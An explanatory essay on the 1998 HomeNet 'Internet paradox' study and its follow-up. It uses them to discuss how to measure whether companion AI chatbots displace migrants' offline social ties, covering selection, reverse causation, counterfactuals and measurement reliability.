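# The HomeNet Internet Paradox and How to Measure Whether Companion AI Displaces Offline Ties among Migrants

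## What is social displacement, and what would show it?

Social displacement is the hypothesis that using a technology reduces contact with other people or weakens ties to them. Researchers have raised it about television, home internet and social media, and now raise it about AI chatbots that people use for company. The best-known early test was HomeNet, a field study of Pittsburgh families who went online in 1995 and 1996. In *Internet paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues reported that the heavier users became lonelier and less socially involved. In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, they reported that these effects had mostly faded by a three-year follow-up.

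The hypothesis is hard to test among migrants because somebody who has just moved to a new country has usually left most friends and relatives behind, and may be lonely before using a chatbot. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), lists refugees and migrants among the groups for whom discrimination or other barriers may make connection harder. If a migrant talks to a chatbot every evening and sees few people, the chatbot may have reduced their time with others, or they may have started using it because they already had little company. Telling these explanations apart requires distinguishing between terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

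### Companion AI and offline ties

Companion AI is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support, romance or social conversation, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Published definitions tend to be narrower. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) quotes one that covers only agents with enough autonomy and social skill to keep up long-term relationships with users. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) reserves "AI companionship" for sustained, emotionally significant interactions with agents designed to simulate intimacy.

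Defining companion AI by how people use it fits their behaviour better than defining it by the product's label. Character.AI is a platform for chatting with invented personas, but when *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked 331 continuing users to describe their relationship with chatbots, 40.5% described a tool, assistant or system and 42.3% described a supportive companion. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but about four in five of the 625 active users recruited for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had used AI for social purposes at some time, even though most used ChatGPT chiefly for productivity. A study that recruited only from dedicated companion apps would miss those people.

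Offline ties are relationships that people maintain at least partly by meeting in person. A colleague who also sends messages at the weekend counts, but a sister abroad whom a migrant can only telephone does not, however close they are. This distinction matters particularly for migrants, who may call home often but have nobody nearby to have dinner with.

### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and the ones they want. Social isolation is having few ties or little contact, whether or not the person feels lonely. An outside observer could in principle judge isolation by counting someone's contacts, but only the person can report loneliness.

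In *Loneliness and the College Student*, the psychologist Letitia Anne Peplau (1987) recalled spending her third year of university in Paris, where she boarded with a French couple and attended lectures at the Sorbonne. She had people around her at home, hundreds more in the lecture hall, and letters from friends and family, but she was still "painfully lonely". The couple were close to divorce and complained to her about each other, and the lectures were so large that she rarely saw the same face twice. She felt better when she made friends with other American students. Conversely, some people live alone, speak to few others and like it that way.

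Measurements support the distinction between social isolation and loneliness. *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support* cites several studies that found only a weak correlation between the two. *Cognitive health risks posed by social isolation and loneliness* reports a correlation of .31 in a sample of older Korean Americans, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

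Peplau (1988), in *Loneliness*, pointed out that people can become lonely because their wants change, even if their relationships don't. For example, few ten-year-olds feel lonely for lack of a dating partner, but many teenagers do. If loneliness is defined as the gap between the relationships people want and those they have, it can also fall because they want less. Someone who gets used to a chatbot might come to want less from other people, and then report less loneliness while seeing fewer friends. So a fall in loneliness does not rule out displacement of offline ties, and a study of displacement has to record contact with people separately from how the person feels about it.

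### Four hypotheses about who gains and who loses

The alternative to displacement is augmentation, the hypothesis that using a technology increases contact with other people. Zhao and colleagues describe how AI assistants could have either effect. If the assistant speeds up work, the user has more free time and may spend some of it with friends. If it answers a question the user would otherwise have asked a colleague, that conversation doesn't happen. Companion chatbots could also increase or reduce contact. A newcomer might practise small talk in the local language with a chatbot and then try it with a neighbour, or might spend an evening chatting with it instead of going to a neighbour's gathering.

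*Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) sets out two more hypotheses, about who benefits most from the internet. The rich get richer hypothesis is that people who already have good social resources gain most, since they have the skills to benefit from a new medium and friends to use it with. The social compensation hypothesis is that people with few ties gain most, because they can find connections and support online that they lack locally. The paper adds that people with satisfying relationships might do worse if they swapped strong ties for weaker ones.

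The following predictions are for two heavy users of companion AI, one with many offline ties and one with few. Each prediction is relative to what the same person would have had with little or no use.

| Hypothesis | Heavy user with many offline ties | Heavy user with few offline ties |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Sees friends less, or grows less close to them; has the most contact to lose | Loses some of the little contact there is, or fails to form new ties |
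| Augmentation | Sees people more | Sees people more |
| Social compensation | Gains little, and may lose if chatting crowds out close friends | Gains most |
| Rich get richer | Gains most | Gains little, or loses |

Displacement and augmentation are claims about the direction of an effect, while social compensation and "rich get richer" are claims about how the effect varies between people. A study that reports only an average can miss this variation. If half the sample have many ties and gain two contacts a week, and the other half have few ties and lose two, the average effect is zero even though displacement has happened to half the sample.

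On the internet, social compensation came largely through other people, as when an isolated person found a support group or an old friend. A chatbot can comfort an isolated person without adding anyone to that person's life, so social compensation could hold for loneliness but not for offline ties. There is some evidence against it even for well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which users with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. However, people who are already doing badly may be the ones who go to a chatbot for support.

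### Time, ties and functions

"Displacement" covers several losses that need not occur together. The most familiar is lost time with people. *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) defines social displacement as social media use replacing face-to-face time, especially with close friends and family, which lowers well-being. This argument assumes that people have a fixed number of hours, so it depends on which activities lose time. Heavy chatbot use alone is weak evidence of lost time with people, because an hour with a chatbot at midnight may replace television rather than, say, a seven o'clock dinner with a flatmate.

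A person's ties can also end or weaken. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) quotes an interview participant who said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, though she may have spent as many hours with him as before. The same work proposes that a partner who is always available and asks for nothing in return may make the compromises of a human relationship feel less worthwhile. These users' own accounts cannot establish how common the experience is or whether the relationships were already weakening. For a newcomer, the equivalent loss may be a friendship that never starts, which a count of broken ties would miss.

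Displacement can also mean the loss of a function, which is something one person does for another, such as lending money, giving advice or listening to a secret. Suppose a man has coffee with a friend every Saturday and used to tell him about his troubles at work. Now he tells a chatbot instead, and he and his friend talk about football. They are still friends and spend as much time together, but the man no longer confides in him. Zhao and colleagues found traces of the reverse when they had people stop using AI for two weeks. In those people's written comments, 7.7% mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI.

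When an offline tie stops serving a function, how much the person loses depends on how well the chatbot replaces it. Peplau drew on the sociologist Robert Weiss, who found that one type of relationship cannot readily stand in for another. For example, a divorced mother with a house full of children may still long for a partner, and a happily married couple who move to Alaska may still lack friends. If that holds for chatbots, an app that is good at listening would do little for someone who lacks a circle of friends. It also could not give practical help, such as picking someone up from a garage when their car breaks down.

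WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) similarly divides social connection into structure (how many people someone knows and how often they are in touch), function (the support they give and receive) and quality (how the relationships feel). Measures of structure would show lost time and lost ties, while measures of quality would show weakened ties. A survey that records only hours spent with friends would show no change for the man with the Saturday coffee.

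### One newcomer, several explanations

Suppose Marta moves to a new country in November. In January she fills in a questionnaire, scores as lonely, and reports that she saw six people socially in the past week. In March she starts using a companion app most evenings. In June she reports seeing four people in the past week.

Marta's social contact dropped after she started using the app, which looks like displacement and may be. She might have turned down invitations because the app was easier, or stopped looking for friends because she felt less need of them.

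Selection into use would produce the same record. Selection occurs when differences that exist before use, such as loneliness, lead some people to use a technology more. Marta was lonely in January. Her loneliness may have led her to use the app in March and may also have separately reduced her contacts by June. This is plausible. In experiments Peplau described, lonely students who met a stranger for five minutes asked fewer questions and talked more about themselves than other students did. Habits like these can keep a person from making friends even without an app. If loneliness explains the change, Marta would have seen four people in June even if she had never used the app.

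Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is the cause. Her contact in June cannot have caused her to download an app in March, but an earlier decline in contact could have. Her contact may have started to fall in February, when the one colleague she got on with changed jobs, and she may have downloaded the app because her evenings were already empty. Questionnaires given only in January and June would not show that the decline came first.

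Something else may have happened in between. If Marta lost her job in April, she also lost her workmates and had more free time to chat. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, a review by Kraut and Burke, names relocating, losing a job and serious illness as events that can shift both internet use and well-being during a study. Researchers call such an event a time-varying confounder. Controlling for her January loneliness in a statistical model would not remove this confounding, because the job loss came after January.

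More than one of these can be true at once. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. According to the results, loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that use may in time make them lonelier. Finding that lonely people choose chatbots therefore does not rule out that chatbots add to their loneliness.

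### What would have happened without the app?

All of these explanations depend on how many people Marta would have seen in June if she had never used the app. This counterfactual number is Y(0), and the number she saw having used the app, which was four, is Y(1). The effect of the app on her contact is Y(1) − Y(0), which is called displacement if it is negative and augmentation if it is positive. Nobody can observe Y(0), because Marta did use the app.

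Marta's January figure of six is an unsafe estimate of how many people she would have reached without the app, especially because newcomers' social lives are changing quickly anyway. Peplau cited a study of first-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 75% were lonely at the start of the autumn term and only 25% were still lonely by spring. If migrants recover in a similar way (and many may not, given the barriers they face), Marta's contacts should be compared with a number that rises over time. Suppose she would have reached ten people a week by June without the app. Then even if she had gone up from six to eight, the app would have reduced her contacts by two. If instead losing her job would have brought her down to four with or without the app, none of the fall from six to four is displacement.

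A single survey cannot supply the missing number. It compares users with non-users at one moment, and the gap between them is the sum of two quantities:

observed gap = effect of use on the users + difference that would have existed without any use

Suppose users see five people a week on average and non-users see nine, an observed gap of −4. If the users would have seen six people without the app, the effect of use is −1 and selection accounts for −3. If they would have seen only four, the effect is +1, which is augmentation, and selection accounts for −5. The survey averages are five and nine in both cases, so a larger sample would make them more precise but would not help to choose between the two accounts.

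This problem has misled researchers. Kraut and Burke's review describes an analysis of survey data on how people kept in touch with particular partners. At a single point in time, people who communicated online with a partner also phoned and met that partner more, which looks like augmentation. But when the researchers followed the same people over time, greater internet use was associated with a decline in visits.

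Surveying people twice helps only if the analysis relates answers across the two surveys. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart and found that the more engaged users spent less time with others in person. But both measures came from the second survey, so the result doesn't show which changed first. Hall and Liu point to a related confusion between differences among people and changes within one person. Heavy users may see fewer friends than light users do, even if nobody sees fewer friends in the weeks when they use the technology more. Only the within-person pattern resembles the displacement hypothesized for somebody like Marta, and even that could arise because a bad week led to both heavier use and less time with friends.

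Random assignment gives the best estimate of how much contact people would have had without a chatbot, though only for groups, never for one person. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, the two groups should be equally lonely on average at the start, so the contact in the group without it estimates what the other group's would have been. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned current ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and the two-week group reported more in-person interaction and less loneliness. That is direct evidence of what happens when established users, most of whom want help with tasks, stop for two weeks. Marta's case differs because she was new to the country, started using an app for company, and kept using it for months.

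## What did the 1998 HomeNet study do and find?

Kraut and his colleagues started HomeNet without a firm prediction about how home internet access would affect people. In a Q&A about the findings published by the Markle Foundation, he said the team had wondered whether families would use the internet more like a telephone or more like a television. His co-author Sara Kiesler had expected benefits, because studies of electronic communication at work had mostly found them. She had also thought depression and social involvement were too stable for a single technology to change. The results surprised them both, and critics soon questioned whether the study's design could support those results.

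### Four steps, one to two years

The researchers recruited 93 Pittsburgh families who had no internet connection at home. Kiesler and colleagues say that they found these families through journalism programmes at four high schools and through four community development organisations. The study then ran as follows:

1. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their background, social lives and well-being before they had access.
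2. In 1995 or 1996, the researchers gave each family a computer and internet access, with email accounts for individual members.
3. Software on the server recorded each person's hours online, email volume and visits to websites, week by week.
4. In May 1997, participants answered the questions about their social lives and well-being again.

According to the New York Times' *Internet use causes depression and loneliness*, about half the group had been online for two years by the second questionnaire, and the other half for one year. Of the 256 participants, 169 (from 73 households) completed both questionnaires, and the 1998 results are about them.

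The server records were a strength, since Kraut's team had found that people report their own internet use with a lot of error. The free equipment was another strength. Most home internet users in 1995 had paid for a connection, so they probably differed from their neighbours in many ways, whereas HomeNet's families got theirs by joining a study. Manning, Kiesler and colleagues (1996) described HomeNet as a field trial with "lowered barriers to use", and the researchers also encouraged participants to go online and helped them with technical problems.

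However, participants chose how many hours to spend online, and all the main results come from comparing people who chose more hours with people who chose fewer. Selection could therefore still affect the results, but only through how much people used the internet, since everyone had access.

### What the questionnaires asked

The table lists the outcomes. The last column gives the direction of change among heavier users relative to lighter users.

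| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | With heavier use |
|---|---|---|
| Family communication | Minutes a day spent talking with members of the household | Declined |
| Local social circle | Number of people in the Pittsburgh area with whom the participant socialised at least once a month | Declined |
| Distant social circle | Number of people outside the area whom the participant sought out to talk to or visit at least once a year | Declined |
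| Perceived social support | Questions about whether others would give comfort, advice or practical help | No clear change |
| Loneliness | Three items from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire | Increased |
| Depressive symptoms | Items from a widely used symptom scale | Increased |
| Stress | A checklist of everyday hassles | Increased |

Only the first two rows come close to measuring offline ties. The distant circle could include a cousin in Ohio whom the participant phoned every Christmas but never saw. The local circle also doesn't capture how often people met, so someone who went from seeing a friend every week to once a month would give the same answer both times.

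The loneliness scale was weak. Its three items had a Cronbach's alpha of .54, where alpha measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale, and researchers usually want at least .70. If a scale has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, then (when the items vary about equally)

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With three items and an alpha of .54, the average correlation between items, *r*, is only about .28, so a person's answer to one loneliness question poorly predicted their answer to another. The alpha is low partly because the scale is short. With the same average correlation, ten items would have had an alpha of about .80.

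### The path model

The researchers analysed the data with a path model, which is a set of linked regressions, covering three times. Time 1 is the questionnaire before access, Time 2 is the period of recorded use, and Time 3 is the second questionnaire. If we leave out the background characteristics that the researchers also held constant, the model for loneliness amounts to two equations:

use at Time 2 = *a* × loneliness at Time 1 + other influences

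loneliness at Time 3 = *b* × use at Time 2 + *c* × loneliness at Time 1 + other influences

The coefficient *a* shows whether people who were lonelier at the start went on to use the internet more, which would be selection into use, and *c* shows how far loneliness persists. The researchers were mainly interested in *b*. Suppose two mothers have the same loneliness score before they get their computers, and one then spends an hour a week online and the other eight. If *b* is positive, the model predicts that the second mother will be lonelier at Time 3.

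The second equation is a lagged-outcome regression, which predicts a later outcome from use while holding the earlier level of that outcome constant. The researchers fitted the same kind of model to each outcome.

### How large were the associations?

The standardised value of *b* was about .15 for loneliness and about .19 for depressive symptoms. A coefficient of .15 means that someone one standard deviation above average in internet use would score .15 standard deviations higher on later loneliness than a similar person with average use. Both associations were statistically significant but small. Squaring the coefficients suggests that differences in use accounted for very roughly 2% of the variation in later loneliness and 4% in later depressive symptoms.

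The abstract of *Internet paradox* also reports that heavier use was associated with declines in family communication and in the size of people's social circle. It does not mention stress, but Kiesler and colleagues included an increase in stress in their later summary of the original results. Neither the abstract nor the summary lists an effect on perceived social support. Most of the measures worsened with heavier use, but heavier users did not clearly come to feel that they had fewer people to rely on. The results were therefore not quite as consistent as Tridas Mukhopadhyay, another member of the team, suggested in saying that the internet seemed to affect the measures "uniformly and negatively".

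HealthyPlace's *social and psychological effects of internet use* reports that each hour online per week was associated with increases of .03 on a 0-to-3 depression scale and .02 on a 1-to-5 loneliness scale, and with a loss of 2.7 people from the participant's social circle. Kraut said that individuals varied widely and that the net effects were not large.

Kiesler described the effect as linear, with no number of hours at which well-being suddenly dropped. If so, ten hours a week online would be associated with .3 points more depression, .2 points more loneliness and 27 fewer contacts. The last figure is hard to believe, and the press figure for the average social circle, 66 people, doesn't match the article's table, so the estimate of lost contacts is best treated as very rough.

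The researchers called the result a paradox because people mostly used the internet to communicate, and communication usually does people good. In *Information and Communication*, Kraut, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (1999) studied 229 people in 110 households during their first year online and found that email drove their internet use more than the web did. Kraut added that using the internet mainly to communicate did not seem to prevent the negative effects.

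### The average participant did not become lonelier

The average loneliness and depression scores of the 169 participants fell between the two questionnaires, and the average size of their distant social circles grew. The headlines could give the opposite impression, that the families became lonelier and more depressed after they went online.

This is compatible with the regression results, because *b* only compares heavier users with lighter ones. Suppose that half the participants are light users whose average loneliness falls from 2.0 to 1.7, and the other half are heavy users whose average falls from 2.0 to 1.9. The overall average drops from 2.0 to 1.8, but *b* is positive because heavy users ended up lonelier than light users who had started at the same level. The coefficient therefore doesn't show that heavier users "became lonelier", since their loneliness may have fallen, but by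 less than that of lighter users.

McKenna and Bargh (2000) wrote in *Plan 9 From Cyberspace* that even the original study's evidence was mainly contrary to the claim that internet use causes depression and isolation. They may have been thinking partly of the falling averages. If so, that goes too far because, as with Marta's contacts, we need to compare the outcome with what would have happened without access. Loneliness might have fallen anyway, for example because teenagers grew up or because people answered differently when they saw the same questions again.

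### The case for a causal effect

Kraut said that because the team had measured people at several points, they could "rule out the possibility" that being isolated, lonely or depressed caused people to use the internet more. His reasons were that the model held each person's starting level constant, and that loneliness at the start did not predict later use (in the equations above, *a* was not distinguishable from zero), nor did depression. By this reasoning, if lonely people had been drawn to the internet, those who were lonely before they had it should have used it more.

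*In defense of the internet* argues that studies linking internet use to poor well-being had generally failed to show causation, and treats HomeNet as the one exception.

The evidence about initial loneliness is better than a single survey could provide, but it probably does not rule out reverse causation or confounding.

One is that the study could easily have missed a modest selection effect. With 169 people, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is about plus or minus .15. An unreliable scale also shrinks the correlations that researchers observe, on average by the square root of its reliability, which is about .73 if we take alpha as the measure of reliability. So if the true correlation between starting loneliness and later use had been .20, the researchers would have expected to see one of about .15, and would have had only about an even chance of finding it statistically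 significant. A true correlation of .20 would be larger than the effect of use on loneliness that they reported. (The weak scale also means that the model only partly removed the influence of earlier loneliness on later loneliness.)

The timing of the measurements is a larger problem. The researchers recorded internet use throughout the period between the questionnaires, but measured loneliness only at the start and end. As with Marta's two questionnaires, someone who became lonely in between and then went online more would look the same as someone whom the internet had made lonely. The finding that loneliness at Time 1 did not predict use doesn't rule this out.

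Time-varying confounders are another possibility, and Kraut mentioned one. Some HomeNet teenagers graduated from high school, moved away to college, and set up email lists to keep in touch with their classmates. Leaving home could reduce a teenager's conversations with family and the number of people he saw in Pittsburgh each month, while giving him a good reason to send more email. If enough of the heavier users were in this position, their family communication and social circles would have shrunk even if the internet had no effect. The model's controls for age and other background characteristics would help only to the extent that they predicted who would leave.

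Attrition may also have distorted the results. The analysis leaves out 87 of the 256 participants, about a third. If busy, happy heavy users were the least likely to return a second questionnaire, the heavy users who remained would look lonelier than heavy users in general. If the loneliest heavy users dropped out instead, the study would have underestimated the association. Because the associations are so small, even a small bias could matter.

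### Would a control group have helped?

The best-known criticism of the study appeared within weeks, when *Critics Pick Apart Study on Internet and Depression* (Caruso, 1998) quoted Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt University professor who edited *Marketing Science*. Hoffman said she would have rejected the paper because it had neither a control group nor a random sample. Without a control group, she argued, nobody knew what had happened to people who were not using the internet. In 1999, *American Psychologist*, which had published the study, printed comments on it by Shapiro, Rierdan and Silverman.

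Kraut replied that the team had started with a control group in 1995 but had struggled to maintain it because its members had little incentive to keep filling in questionnaires. In the Markle Foundation's questions and answers, he also argued that comparing heavy users with light users was the best way to see what people give up by going online. People can describe what they do on the internet, he said, but can't easily report what they would have done instead.

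That defence is reasonable because light users do provide a comparison, but they chose how much to use the internet and may have differed from heavy users in other ways. A group of similar families without computers would have shown whether loneliness was falling anyway, which would have helped to interpret the averages. But it would not have explained why some members of connected families used the internet much more than others. To deal with this self-selection, the researchers would have needed to assign access or use at random.

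Kraut also told Caruso that the changes were too big to be likely to have occurred by chance, but Hoffman's criticism was not about chance. A statistically significant association probably isn't a fluke of who happened to be in the sample, but its significance doesn't show whether the internet, selection into use or a move to college produced it.

The researchers were more careful about some claims than others. Columbia University's *Online blues* said that they had been cautious and blamed the media for turning a small association into an established cause. Caruso reported that the team clearly had made causal claims, and pointed to a press release that suggested moving computers from teenagers' bedrooms into shared family rooms. Both accounts are partly right. Kraut said openly that he did not know how stable or general the results were, or what produced them. But he was confident that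 the internet had caused the changes in the people he studied, and the study's design supports that claim less strongly than he suggested.

### Lost time and weaker ties

The researchers offered two explanations for how internet use might have harmed people. One was that it took time and attention away from other activities. Kiesler gave the example of a teenager who types in his room instead of joining a game of softball or going to a party where he doesn't know anyone. The other was Kraut's worry that with online contact "the easy is driving out the good". He compared the internet to television. He said adults watched more than two hours of television a day and spent less than an hour visiting and talking with friends, although they much preferred socialising, because television is easier.

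The other explanation was that people were replacing strong ties with weak ones. A strong tie is a close relationship in which people support each other in many ways, and a weak tie is a more superficial or occasional one. The New York Times reported the researchers' hypothesis that relationships kept up without meeting in person do not provide the same support. A friend in an online discussion group cannot babysit at short notice or come out for a coffee. On this account, someone could spend as much time talking to people as before and still end up lonelier, because they were less close to the people they talked to.

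HomeNet's measures fit the first explanation somewhat better. Heavier users' family communication declined, as we would expect if time online replaced time with family, though the study did not record which activities people gave up to go online. If heavier users were swapping neighbours for distant acquaintances, as the weak-ties explanation holds, their distant circles should have grown relative to those of lighter users, but they declined instead. Participants may not have counted people they knew only online when they answered the question about distant circles, or the new relationships may have been too brief to qualify.

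Both explanations were only hypotheses. The researchers did not measure how close people felt to each member of their circle, so they could not check whether weak ties had replaced strong ones. Kiesler called the idea that people should talk more with local friends and less with strangers online "just speculation", and Kraut said that the team did not really understand the mechanisms even in their own sample.

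### An unusually sociable sample

Hoffman also complained that the researchers had not chosen participants at random. Charles Brownstein, a former director at the National Science Foundation, told Caruso that the results had no statistical relevance to internet users outside the study. Kraut said the team had deliberately avoided random selection because it wanted groups of people who already knew each other, so that it could observe any shift between existing relationships.

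A random sample would have helped show how far the results apply to other people, but it would not have strengthened the causal argument, since lonely people in a random sample can also choose to use the internet heavily. Bargh and McKenna (2004), in *The Internet and Social Life*, call HomeNet's participants a convenience sample and the increases in depression and loneliness "reliable but small". Brownstein's verdict is too harsh, because researchers regularly learn about causes from non-random samples. The choice of sample matters only if the participants differed from other people in ways that would change the effect.

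The choice of families and the timing of the study probably affected its results. Kiesler and colleagues later conceded that the families had started with more social involvement and stronger ties than the general population, and that few of their relatives and friends were online in 1995 and 1996. They suggested that the internet might have disrupted relationships that were already working well, and that a more socially deprived sample, or one that started when more people were connected, might have benefited.

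The suggestion is plausible, but it could not be tested properly with HomeNet's original data because nearly everyone in the study went online in the same city at about the same time. When the 1998 article came out, Kiesler was already asking whether the effects would last or fade as the novelty wore off. Most of them faded in the follow-up, but it is unclear whether the people or the internet had changed.

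## Did the HomeNet effects last?

Most of the HomeNet effects did not last. The HomeNet team gave its families a third questionnaire in February 1998, when about half the participants had been online for nearly three years and the rest for about two. Kiesler and colleagues analysed the 208 people who had filled in at least two of the three questionnaires. Over the whole period, only the rise in stress persisted. Heavier use no longer predicted less family communication or smaller social circles, and its links with loneliness and depressive symptoms had changed.

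The team also followed a new sample in 1998 and 1999, in which heavier users mostly did better than lighter ones. The original families mostly showed no overall effect at follow-up. Some later writers have confused the two groups. Bargh and McKenna wrote that a follow-up of the original sample had found positive outcomes on nearly all measures, and Science News' *The Social Net* also credited the original households with the gains.

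### The original families

The researchers fitted the same kind of lagged-outcome regression as before, but to two periods. The first ran from the initial questionnaire to May 1997, and the second from May 1997 to February 1998. They then tested whether the association between internet use and each outcome differed between the periods.

Depressive symptoms rose with heavier internet use before May 1997 and fell with heavier use afterwards. Loneliness also rose with heavier use before May 1997, but had no association with use after that. Both differences between the periods were statistically significant.

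The loneliness result does not show that heavier users recovered. The later regression compares people who were equally lonely in May 1997, so a coefficient of zero means only that heavier use stopped adding to loneliness. Suppose heavy use had left someone .15 standard deviations lonelier than a similar light user by May 1997, and 60% of that gap remained at the next questionnaire. With no further effect of use, the gap in February 1998 would still be .09 standard deviations. The evidence of recovery is better for depressive symptoms, where the later coefficient was negative.

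For social circles and family communication, Kiesler and colleagues report no overall effect across the two to three years, and no difference between the periods. The early declines may have stopped or reversed, or they may have continued at a size too small to detect. With 208 people, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is about ±.14. The later period also lasted only nine months, compared with a year or more for the earlier one, so any effect had less time to build up.

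Stress kept rising, somewhat more for adults than for teenagers, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows why stress rose. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), the team guessed that people had more messages to handle, or that complicated tasks such as downloading music frustrated them. If either guess is right, the stress came from the effort of using the internet and is weak evidence of whether people were losing friends.

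### A new panel, and an experiment that failed

For the second study, the researchers advertised in local newspapers for people who had bought a new computer or television in the past six months. Kiesler and colleagues report a sample of 446 people in 216 households, while the abstract of *Internet Paradox Revisited* reports 406 people. Participants answered questionnaires in February 1998, six months later, and in February 1999, with response rates of 96% for the first and about 83% for each of the others. This time the researchers neither encouraged people to go online nor helped them with technical problems.

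The researchers tried to deal with self-selection by randomly offering free internet service to half of the households that had bought a computer and giving the other half $225 for taking part. This is an encouragement design, which randomises an incentive or invitation to use something rather than the use itself. It depended on the offer getting one group online while the other mostly stayed offline.

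Within six months, however, 84% of the control households had got internet access on their own, compared with 94% of the households with the free offer. The offer therefore changed whether a household was online in only about one case in ten. If internet access gave people two extra hours a week with friends, the two groups would have differed by an average of only about 0.2 hours, which would take a far larger sample to detect.

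In hindsight this isn't surprising, because people who had just bought a computer in 1998 were among the likeliest to want a connection, and the researchers had paid the controls to answer questionnaires, not to stay offline. The $225 could have helped pay for a subscription. Kraut and Burke later argued in *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* that random assignment is generally impractical for studying the internet's long-term effects, because few people in developed countries would agree to give it up for long.

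The team combined the two groups and went back to comparing people by how much they used the internet, so the results could again be biased by selection. The television buyers, of whom only 28% had internet access after six months, provided a comparison group with much less internet use, but people had chosen which product to buy. The researchers included a variable for whether each participant came from a television or a computer household. This adjusts for average differences between the two kinds of household, but not for the differences that led some computer buyers to go online much more than others.

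### How well did people report their own use?

Server records were available only for households with the free service, so the main analysis relied on people's own reports. Answers to the questions about use were consistent with one another (alpha was .86), but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. For the participants with records, the researchers compared the self-reports with the number of sessions logged over the previous eight weeks. The correlation was .55 at the second questionnaire (114 people) and .42 at the third (106 people). The two measures therefore shared only about 30% and 18% of their variation (the squared correlations).

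Some of the mismatch comes from differences in the measures. In a count of sessions, a five-minute session counts the same as a three-hour one, and the home records would miss use at work. Much of the rest is probably recall error. Random error would weaken the associations, as with HomeNet's loneliness scale, but other errors could create a false one. For example, someone in a good mood might overestimate both how often they go online and how often they see friends. The original study's server records largely avoided this problem.

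### What changed with heavier use

The table gives the main coefficients for the whole panel. A p-value is the probability of seeing a coefficient at least that far from zero if there were no association.

| Outcome | Coefficient for internet use | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Size of local social circle | .12 | below .01 |
| Size of distant social circle | .15 | below .01 |
| Face-to-face contact with friends and family | .09 | below .05 |
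| Trust in people | .07 | below .05 |
| Community involvement | .03 | below .10 |
| Positive mood | .14 | below .001 |
| Stress | .01 | below .05 |
| Knowledge of the Pittsburgh area | −.03 | below .05 |
| Wish to stay in the Pittsburgh area | −.13 | below .05 |

These figures are more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size. In a sample of about 446, a standardised coefficient of .01 would normally be far from significant, so the coefficients may not all be on the same scale. Kiesler and colleagues list no average effect on loneliness or depressive symptoms, and they found none on telephone contact or physical health.

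The face-to-face result is the most direct evidence on offline ties, and it favours augmentation. In the panel, television viewing was the only home activity that declined overall as people gained internet access over the year, and nearly all of that decline was among adults. This weakens the argument that time online must replace time with people, though some participants may still have spent less time with friends.

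As in the original study, the researchers related each outcome to internet use during the same interval, so reverse causation remains possible. It could explain the last row of the table, since people who already planned to leave Pittsburgh had good reason to look online for jobs elsewhere.

### Did the rich get richer?

The panel's averages hid differences between people. The researchers tested whether the association between Internet use and each outcome depended on extraversion (how outgoing someone is) or perceived social support. With heavier use, extraverts gained more than introverts in community involvement and self-esteem, and fared better on loneliness, negative mood and time pressure.

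For loneliness, the coefficient on the interaction between use and extraversion was −.08. If all the variables are standardised, this means

effect of use on loneliness = average effect − .08 × extraversion

If the average effect is zero, heavier internet use predicts slightly less loneliness (−.08) for someone one standard deviation more outgoing than average, and slightly more (+.08) for someone one standard deviation less outgoing. According to Carnegie Mellon News, Kraut told the New York Times that internet use seemed to hurt introverts' social well-being.

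The evidence about social support is much weaker. Only two interactions were significant: people with more initial support gained more in family communication and in computer skill. The researchers measured about two dozen outcomes, so they would expect about one significant interaction by chance even if support made no difference. Five interactions with extraversion were significant, all favouring extraverts, which is harder to attribute to chance. The abstract of *Internet Paradox Revisited* nevertheless gives the two traits equal weight, and says that people with less support had worse outcomes.

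Extraversion is a personality trait, not a number of friends. An outgoing woman who moved to Pittsburgh last month would count as "rich" on extraversion even if she knew nobody there. The panel results suggest that her personality might help her benefit from the internet, but they provide little evidence about the effect of her lack of local ties.

Kraut and Burke describe a later study by Kraut's group, which surveyed a panel of 922 people from a national sample of US households three times over a year, starting in late 2000. More online communication with friends and family predicted a decline in depression, whatever people's initial social resources. Using the internet to meet new people or spend time in groups of strangers predicted an increase in depression, and the increase was larger for people who had started with more social resources. Kraut and Burke suggest that time with strangers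 may have replaced time with closer friends, and that people with few friends had less of that time to lose.

### Why did the result change?

The HomeNet team's preferred explanation was that the internet had improved. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* quotes their suggestion that it "may have become a more hospitable place over time". In their account, few of the participants' friends and relatives were online at first, but they joined as the number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. A teenager emailing people in 1995 was therefore often spending time away from his closest friends, but by 1998 he might have been writing to them. The team also credited better services, such as instant messaging and more useful local and health information.

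But the participants had changed too. By 1998 they had two or three years of practice, and the novelty may have worn off. Kiesler and colleagues acknowledge that following the same people cannot separate the effects of experience from those of a changing internet, because the participants gained experience as the internet changed. Comparing families who started in 1995 with those who started in 1996 might have helped a little, since the 1995 group had more experience on any given date. But the gap was only about a year, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

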